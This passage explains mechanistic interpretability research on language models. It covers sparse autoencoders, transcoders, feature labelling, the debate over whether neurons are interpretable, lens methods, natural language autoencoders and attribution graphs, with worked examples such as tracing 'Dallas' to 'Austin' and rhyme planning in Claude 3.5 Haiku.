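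The leading explanation has been *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept gets a direction in the space of activations (a fixed pattern across many neurons) instead of its own neuron. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but if the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with n.

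Two neurons can represent three concepts in this way, for example with the directions (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for bridges. To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later layer multiplies the activation by the concept's direction, number by number, adds up the products and treats negative results as zero. A picture of a cat gives the activation (1, 0), which measures 1 for cats and 0 for the others. A picture of a cat and a car gives (0.5, 0.87), which measures 0.5 for cats, 0.5 for cars and 0 for bridges, so both concepts look half as strong as they are. The scheme therefore works well only if concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most concepts because any one text or picture involves very few of them.

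Small networks trained on artificial data do learn arrangements like this, but polysemantic neurons alone don't prove that a large model does the same. For example, a network with two neurons and only two concepts could store the concepts as (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though each concept could have had its own neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders

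If a network stores concepts as overlapping directions, researchers have to find the directions before they can name them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns them from the activations at one point in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list f of feature activations, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of x:

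f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ), x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Each column of the matrix W_d is the direction of one feature, and bₑ and b_d are learned constants. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over activations from a large body of text. The first term penalises differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises feature activations, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, and λ sets the balance. The columns of W_d have a fixed length, because otherwise training could evade the penalty by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the columns.

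Suppose an activation is (1.3, 2.2, 0.7), and the SAE has learned a direction of (0.6, 0.8, 0) for French text and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for food, along with many others. The encoder returns 2 for French, 1 for food and 0 for everything else, so a reader can now interpret the activation as mostly French and partly food. The decoder adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) to get (1.2, 2.2, 0.8). The squared error is 0.02. With λ at 0.01, the penalty is 0.03, for a total loss of 0.05.

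*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this method on a one-layer language model and split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. By 2024, Anthropic had trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The penalty also makes the remaining features look weaker than they are, so many newer SAEs drop it and keep only the strongest feature activations.

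The method assumes that a concept is a direction, that a longer vector means more of the concept, and that combining two concepts means adding their vectors. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tested the last two assumptions by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. Hewitt found a vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on its length. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated third.

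Hewitt searched for these vectors with gradient descent, so ordinary text may never produce them. Hewitt responds that nobody has given a good reason to consider the directions from SAEs more natural. The experiments don't measure how often the model's own activations behave this way, but they show that a feature's meaning can't be inferred from its direction without checking its effects.

### Transcoders

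An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the network computed it. A *transcoder* has almost the same structure, but researchers train it to imitate a whole MLP. It receives the MLP's input x and tries to produce the MLP's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, where f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ) and ŷ = W_d f + b_d.

For feature i, row eᵢ of Wₑ is the direction in the residual stream that activates it, and column dᵢ of W_d is the direction it adds to the stream. The direct connection from feature i in one layer to feature j in a later one is therefore the product eⱼ · dᵢ, which is the same for every prompt. If the product is 0.5 and feature i has an activation of 2, feature i adds 1 to the input of feature j, ignoring the stream's normalisation. Two SAE features on either side of an MLP have no such fixed connection, because the MLP is nonlinear and the effect of one feature on the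 other depends on everything else in the stream.

Networks often build up one concept over several layers, and separate transcoders would find a copy of it in each. A *cross-layer transcoder* avoids the copies by letting a feature read from the stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_d^(k→ℓ) f_k + b_ℓ, summed over layers k ≤ ℓ.

A cross-layer transcoder for a model with 32 layers needs 528 decoder matrices, instead of the 32 needed by per-layer transcoders. Its simpler picture is also less accurate, since a feature that jumps from layer 5 to layer 20 may stand in for a series of steps that the real network takes in between. Both kinds of transcoder imitate the original MLP, and could produce the right output through a different computation.

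Even with a perfect set of features, some connections would be meaningless. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so two features can have a large product eⱼ · dᵢ by accident. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights if they have no effect on the model's behaviour or make it worse. Anthropic researchers had already found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

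### Giving features names

Nobody can label millions of features by hand. In 2023, a team at OpenAI automated the job for neurons in two steps. One language model reads text excerpts with the neuron's activation marked on each token and writes a short description. A second model, given only the description and new text, predicts the activation on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

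Suppose the description is "names of French towns" and the new text is "We drove from Lyon to Milan". The second model guesses a high activation on "Lyon" and zero elsewhere. If the neuron also responds strongly to "Milan", the correlation drops, and "names of European towns" would score better. A low score may mean either that the neuron has no theme or that the first model missed it.

On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features from many models, one feature in an SAE trained on layer 32 of Qwen3-32B has the one-word label "clamping", written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Someone who sees this feature listed as a cause of a decision can't tell from the label alone whether it concerns workshop tools, blood vessels or limits on a number in a program.

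Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before describing them, and scored the descriptions in more demanding ways. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a description that is too broad can still pass. For example, if a neuron responds only to tennis, the description "sport" would still separate tennis reports from random text.

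Another test measured whether a description captured the neuron's effect on the model. The researchers removed the neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

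A name based only on what activates a neuron can leave out the neuron's effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron promotes the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel, but the neuron's automatically generated description does not mention "John".

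### The case for returning to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence against neurons. Cammarata helped produce some of that evidence and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Its main estimates are for Qwen3-32B. In modern models like this one, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two *poles* separately. By these estimates, roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

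These numbers are far from the earlier ones. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and the OpenAI project, which Cammarata started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

The essay's best evidence concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier that had shaped the views of much of the field. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. According to Cammarata, faults in the architecture had overloaded the later layers, and weak tools made them look worse. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed for different reasons. In the improved network, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata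 then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that a small network will combine unrelated concepts when it runs out of neurons.

Cammarata also withdraws the original example of superposition, a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. The network seemed to store a car feature across a group of unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recover, but no later neuron uses that combination.

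Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from neurons that start responding to new, related triggers during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last triggers look unrelated without the step between them.

Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by looking at the fixed vector each neuron adds to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

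Neurons also have the practical advantage that their contributions sum exactly to the MLP's output and nobody has to train a second network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide, and built circuits from the neurons. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

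### What counts as one job

The 90% figure depends heavily on how one counts. A neuron that responds to one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated concept at its negative pole counts as two clean poles. The count also depends on whether "diy" and "do it yourself" are treated as one concept, and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. One neuron activates strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for sea voyages in general and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges all this, describes the percentages as rough, and considers it more important to know why concepts share a neuron than to count them.

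Whether the "John" neuron is polysemantic depends on whether one considers its inputs or its output. It responds to both software and scripture, which is what earlier researchers meant by polysemantic, but its output does only one thing. Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1% measures how often two unrelated concepts occur together in one case, so it doesn't contradict the older observation that a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. They also interpreted the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which can identify only some of a vector's content.

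Tigges and colleagues try to avoid arguments about categories by grouping a neuron's strong activations into *modes*, based on which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons they studied had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though they accept that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert blocks, the MLPs that the router chooses between, increased the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%.

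Much of the criticism so far concerns that last result. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched another block that processes every token. With this block included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, although 12% was enough when inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts give little evidence about whether each neuron has a clear function, but reading hundreds of thousands of neurons for each token is hard even if each one does.

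In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the tokens by similarity without the router made the neurons look almost as selective. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire studies used and wants results for nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron may function differently in ordinary text than in the unusual cases that worry safety researchers.

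Defenders of sparse dictionaries (SAEs and transcoders) think neurons are the wrong units. Two months before Cammarata's essay, Turner and colleagues wrote that each neuron's activation contributes to several features of the computation, depending on context, and described dictionary learning as a way to separate those features. The disagreement is partly about whether to put the complexity in the set of units or in the circuit. For a neuron with three modes, a dictionary can provide three separately named features, whereas the neuron approach keeps one unit and uses the surrounding circuit to tell which mode is active.

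Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a layer's residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction made a model worse at predicting text, usually to about the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that SAEs could still be useful and that researchers didn't yet know how to judge their quality.

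Evidence from an older network supports the case for dictionaries. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that neurons explained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, less completely and less understandably than principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. But Cammarata argues that newer architectures made neurons cleaner, and a result from AlexNet can't refute that.

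Both sides could be right about different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. In that case, even if the MLP neurons were easy to interpret, researchers would still need a way to interpret the residual stream.

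### Reading the residual stream as a list of words

Researchers increasingly translate activations into words. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks down completely into understandable parts. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team now gives more weight to work that can help with safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

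The simplest way to read the residual stream is the *logit lens*, which multiplies the stream at an intermediate layer by the matrix that normally produces the final scores and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer, which is reasonable near the end of the network but fails in earlier layers, where the lists become hard to interpret.

The *Jacobian lens*, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), first converts the vector into the form it would have at the last layer. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here, it records how much each number in the final stream would change if each number in the stream at layer ℓ changed slightly. The method averages this table over many positions and prompts:

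J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

In this formula, h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and position t. The average runs over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. The scores for an activation h are then

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W_U is the output matrix and norm is the final normalisation step. If J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

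The gradient on a single prompt reflects both a vector's general tendency to make the model say a word and how the model uses the vector in that prompt. Averaging over prompts keeps the general tendency. Because the lens includes later positions, it can also pick up words that the model is not about to write. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list in a range of layers. When it had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the later layers and "seven" in still later ones.

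### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses what the lens finds, the researchers swap concepts. Each token in the vocabulary has its own lens vector, a row of W_U J_ℓ. Let V contain the vectors for two tokens, such as "Soccer" and "Rugby". The method measures how much of each vector the activation contains, c = V⁺h, and exchanges the two amounts:

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c).

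V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which gives the amounts that fit best. If the amounts are 5 for "Soccer" and 1 for "Rugby", swapping them makes them 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the activation the same.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer" when asked to think of a sport and name it. After the swap, it answered "Rugby". The researchers repeated this for 14 categories, always choosing a new item from outside the model's ten most likely answers. In 88% of trials, the swap moved the new item into the top five.

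Some success was to be expected, since the lens vectors are derived from effects on output words. The researchers then tested whether other parts of the activation could have the same effect. They recorded the model's full vector for a concept just before the model answered a request to talk about that concept, and split the vector into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. With both parts scaled to the same size, swaps along the lens part moved the new item into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When the researchers also held the lens coordinates fixed in later layers, swaps along the remainder had no effect.

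Multi-step questions are a harder test because the swapped concept is an intermediate step, not the answer. If a model calculates 3² − 2 by first getting nine, replacing "nine" with "sixteen" should change its answer to fourteen. If it still answers seven, it must have reached the answer some other way, even though "nine" was on the list. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* concludes that the model's unwritten reasoning uses the lens vectors. With these vectors suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences but struggled with more complex reasoning.

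### What the lens misses

The basic lens has a vector only for concepts that fit in a single token. "Golden Gate Bridge" has none, so a reader sees at best a few related words and has to guess the rest. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens's word lists are mostly noise. The lens vectors active at any moment account for at most 10% of the variance in the stream.

A concept missing from the lens's list may still have played a part in the answer, because a model can use information that never appears there. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage that called for an adjective next. The model supplied one, but "adjective" didn't appear in the list while the model processed the passage. The word did appear when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next.

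Later versions mainly deal with the noise. To calculate the Jacobians, the R-lens replaces ordinary gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output's score back through the layers. The J++ lens, introduced by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, also uses this method. Because some positions have very noisy gradients that spoil the average, the J++ lens also groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly discards the bad groups. The J++ lens was more reliable than the other two at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, although Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the work as preliminary.

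### Reading an activation as a paragraph

A list of words can't express how the concepts relate to one another. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate an activation into a few short paragraphs instead. Like an SAE, a *natural language autoencoder* compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is text. It consists of two networks made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V writes a description z of the activation h, and the reconstructor R tries to recover h from the description alone. Training minimises

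L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description that V wrote for h.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model reads some text, and the researchers record the residual stream at one middle-to-late layer.
2. The verbaliser receives this vector in place of a word's embedding and writes a description.
3. The reconstructor reads the description and produces a vector.
4. The reconstructor learns from its error by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the two vectors are.

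The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because it picks its words by sampling, and gradients can't pass back through that choice. A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when given a vector from a middle layer in place of a word, because it has never received such an input. The researchers therefore first trained both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. At that stage, the reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and after the main training they explained 60% to 80%.

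The loss doesn't reward the verbaliser for readable or truthful descriptions, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. The head start and a penalty for drifting too far keep the descriptions in normal language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", ending the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about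 half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

The same description also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and quoted a sentence about painting in a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the general theme. For a text about a dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Training probably encourages this, because naming another king from the same dynasty may lead the reconstructor to nearly the same vector as a correct description would.

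Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and ignore isolated details. They have used the method in audits of new Claude models and checked the findings with other methods. A reader can check a claim about the prompt against the prompt itself, but has no such record of what the model was thinking and did not write.

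## How is a decision traced through a language model's internal features?

A feature can be active in a model without contributing to its answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If a feature for Texas is active at that point, the model may have used it as a step towards the answer, or the feature may become active whenever Dallas is mentioned. To find out, researchers change the feature and measure the effect on the answer. They also trace how features affect one another to look for a *circuit*, a small set of features and connections that produces the behaviour.

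### Copying activations between runs

*Activation patching* uses two prompts with different answers, such as the Dallas prompt x and a copy x′ with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The target m could be the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs the Dallas prompt again with one activation v replaced by its value from the Oakland run. The rest of the network continues from there:

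effect of v = m(x with v set to v(x′)) − m(x).

If m falls from 4 to −3, the activation carried most of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. If m stays at 4, the later layers either did not use the activation or got the same information from elsewhere. The copied value comes from a real prompt, so it usually disrupts the model less than setting the activation to zero would.

Testing every activation this way takes a run for each, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at every token position. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

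effect of v ≈ (v(x′) − v(x)) × ∂m/∂v.

The estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It is gradient × input applied inside the network, with the second prompt as the baseline. If a neuron's activation is 2 for Dallas and 5 for Oakland, and the gradient is −0.4, the estimated effect is (5 − 2) × −0.4 = −1.2. But if the next step in the network responds to this neuron only when its activation is above 3, the gradient at 2 is zero and the estimate misses the effect of raising the activation to 5. Estimates are therefore best used to pick candidates for real patching.

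### Scoring a circuit

Once researchers have ranked the components, they can keep the top ones as a circuit C, ablate the rest, and check whether the behaviour survives. Let m(M) be the target for the full model, m(∅) the target with everything ablated, and m(C) the target with only the circuit intact. Let m(rest) be the target with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. Then

circuit faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

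circuit completeness = [m(rest) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

If the score difference is 4 for the full model, 0 for the fully ablated model and 3.6 for the circuit alone, circuit faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If the score difference is 0.4 for the rest of the network, circuit completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the rest of the network should not be able to produce the behaviour. Completeness means something different for Integrated Gradients, where it is the property that attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and for the baseline.

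The completeness score shows when a circuit leaves out a backup route. If a model has two separate routes to an answer and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them has a perfect faithfulness score of 1. Its completeness score is also 1, the worst result, because the other route still produces the answer when the circuit is removed.

Researchers usually average m over many prompts, so a circuit can score high and still fail on some of them. The score can also depend on the ablation method, such as whether researchers replace activations with their averages or with zeros. Miller and colleagues found such scores highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices of this kind. A high score also doesn't show what the parts of a circuit do.

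### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., March 2025) introduced a method for drawing the circuit behind a single output, using features that people can label. The method produces an *attribution graph*, which has a node for each prompt token, active feature and likely output. Its edges measure how strongly one node affects another.

The method first replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce their outputs. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The resulting *replacement model* only roughly approximates the original. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

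To explain a particular output, the researchers make the copy match the original model exactly on that prompt. At every layer and position, they add an *error term*, the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives "Austin" exactly the same probability as the original. This match isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would guarantee it even if the features were useless.

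In a graph for one sample prompt on the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through features, and the rest came from error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% came from the tokens through features. Nobody can interpret an error term, and the graph doesn't show what caused it.

With attention and normalisation frozen, each active feature affects the input of later features linearly. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

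A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t),

where aₛ is the source's activation. The weight w(s→t) adds up every route between the two features through attention heads and the residual stream, leaving out routes through other features. The total input to feature t is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature for Dallas has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for Texas. It contributes 2 to the Texas feature's input. If a feature for the word "state" contributes 0.4 and an error term contributes 0.1, the total is 2.5. No rule for splitting shared credit is necessary at this step, just as with the film-review program that adds a weight for each word. However, the weights depend on the frozen attention, so the sum is exact only for this prompt.

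Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges entering each node to sum to 1, and add up the strength of all paths with the same series that CAGE uses for pieces of text. They then keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence that remains. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. In one example, the standard threshold left 55 nodes and a looser one left 236.

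Finally, the researchers group features that play the same role on this prompt into *supernodes*. For the Dallas prompt, the "Texas" group contains several features that respond to different aspects of Texas. Another feature responds to landmarks in central Texas, but it belongs in the "say Austin" group because here it mainly promotes the token "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but none of the methods they tried produced all the groups they needed. The simplified diagram therefore depends on human judgement about which differences between features matter.

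### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the Dallas prompt, they found four main paths:

- The "Dallas" features, with some help from "state", activate the "Texas" features.
- The "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general.
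- "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" group.
- A shortcut runs from "Dallas" straight to "say Austin".

An attribution to the words of the prompt would probably highlight "Dallas" and "capital", but it couldn't show whether the model first identified the state or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes, and it includes Texas, which isn't in the prompt.

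But the graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. They typically multiplied a group's activations by a negative number such as −2, because setting them to zero often changed the output too little. When they suppressed "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" weakened, while "say a capital" hardly changed. The model then named other states' capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely intact, and suppressing "say a capital" led to answers that weren't capitals. The model therefore seems to determine the place and the kind of answer separately before combining them.

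The researchers then replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They ran the prompt about Oakland, noted which features represented California, and activated those features in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. They did the same with features from prompts about other places. The table gives strengths as multiples of the features' activation.

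| Features activated in place of "Texas" | Strength | Model's top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt still mentioned Dallas in all these runs, but the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" was too weak to keep "Austin" as the top answer. This is good evidence that the model's answer depended on the state it had identified. The features for places that aren't US states needed much stronger activation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into a circuit for a question about a state.

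Some direct effects between features have to match the graph, because Lindsey and colleagues hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer and also keep the attention weights fixed during an intervention. Since those matches don't test the graph, the informative results are the knock-on effects in later layers and, above all, the changes in the model's answer. The researchers chose the labels and groups before running these tests, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.

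Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts with the 18-layer model. They ablated every feature in each graph and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. Predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later, which is one reason to doubt that the replacement model always works the same way as the original.

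### Why the model attended where it did

The Dallas graph can show information moving from "Dallas" to a later position, but not why an attention head at that position attended to "Dallas". For some prompts, the reason for the attention is the most important part of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph correctly traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model produced that word.

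Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part in July 2025. Before the softmax, a head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the one looking back (the query) and the one it may attend to (the key). If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ aᵢbⱼ (uᵢ · W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors.

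Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, bⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the key position, and W is a fixed matrix for the head. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend to the key position. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so researchers know which heads to examine.

In the Sally example, earlier heads had marked the first "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads detected names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues kept these heads from detecting the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

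The method also showed how the model checks a statement. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to help check whether 18 + 5 is 23. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

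Including attention makes tracing harder because the number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore switched to SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, which limits each edge to a single layer. But edges that pass through an MLP are then no longer linear, so they may describe only how the model responds to very small changes on the prompt being studied. The method also doesn't automatically explain why a head didn't attend to other positions, even though more attention to one position means less for the others.

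### Planning a rhyme

Attribution graphs can also show a model preparing a word long before writing it. Given the line from the natural language autoencoder experiment, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

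With the line written up to "starving", the model ended it with "rabbit" 81% of the time and "habit" 19% of the time. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break raised "habit" to 95%. The planned word also affected the words before it. With the line written only up to "His hunger was", suppressing "rabbit" made the model continue with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". In 25 other poems, activating features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end the line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

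Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have no feature for some of the words.

Smaller open models do much less planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans only if an internal representation of a future word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the text leading up to it. This definition is stricter than requiring only that researchers can predict the word from the model's activations. For example, researchers can easily predict the output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the model doesn't need a plan to produce it.

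Hanna and Ameisen first tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to anticipate the word "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Ablating the features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely but hardly affected "a", the more common choice. Boosting these features had a much weaker effect when the researchers froze all others, so the "accountant" features work largely through other features that promote "an".

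On rhyming couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified the rhyme in advance. But even these models seldom planned far ahead, and the planned rhyme did not affect the words before it. The "rabbit" result is therefore evidence only about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Reaching a diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked it to choose one other symptom to ask about. The patient was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

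Features for pre-eclampsia were active even though the prompt didn't name the condition. Their strongest input came from features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure. Weaker features represented an alternative diagnosis of a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a common symptom of that disorder. The model's original choice of question therefore depended on a diagnosis it had not written down.

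In a textbook case of a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, which is a sensible question. But the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the likely causes or reached the question through cruder associations.

### When the graph explains little

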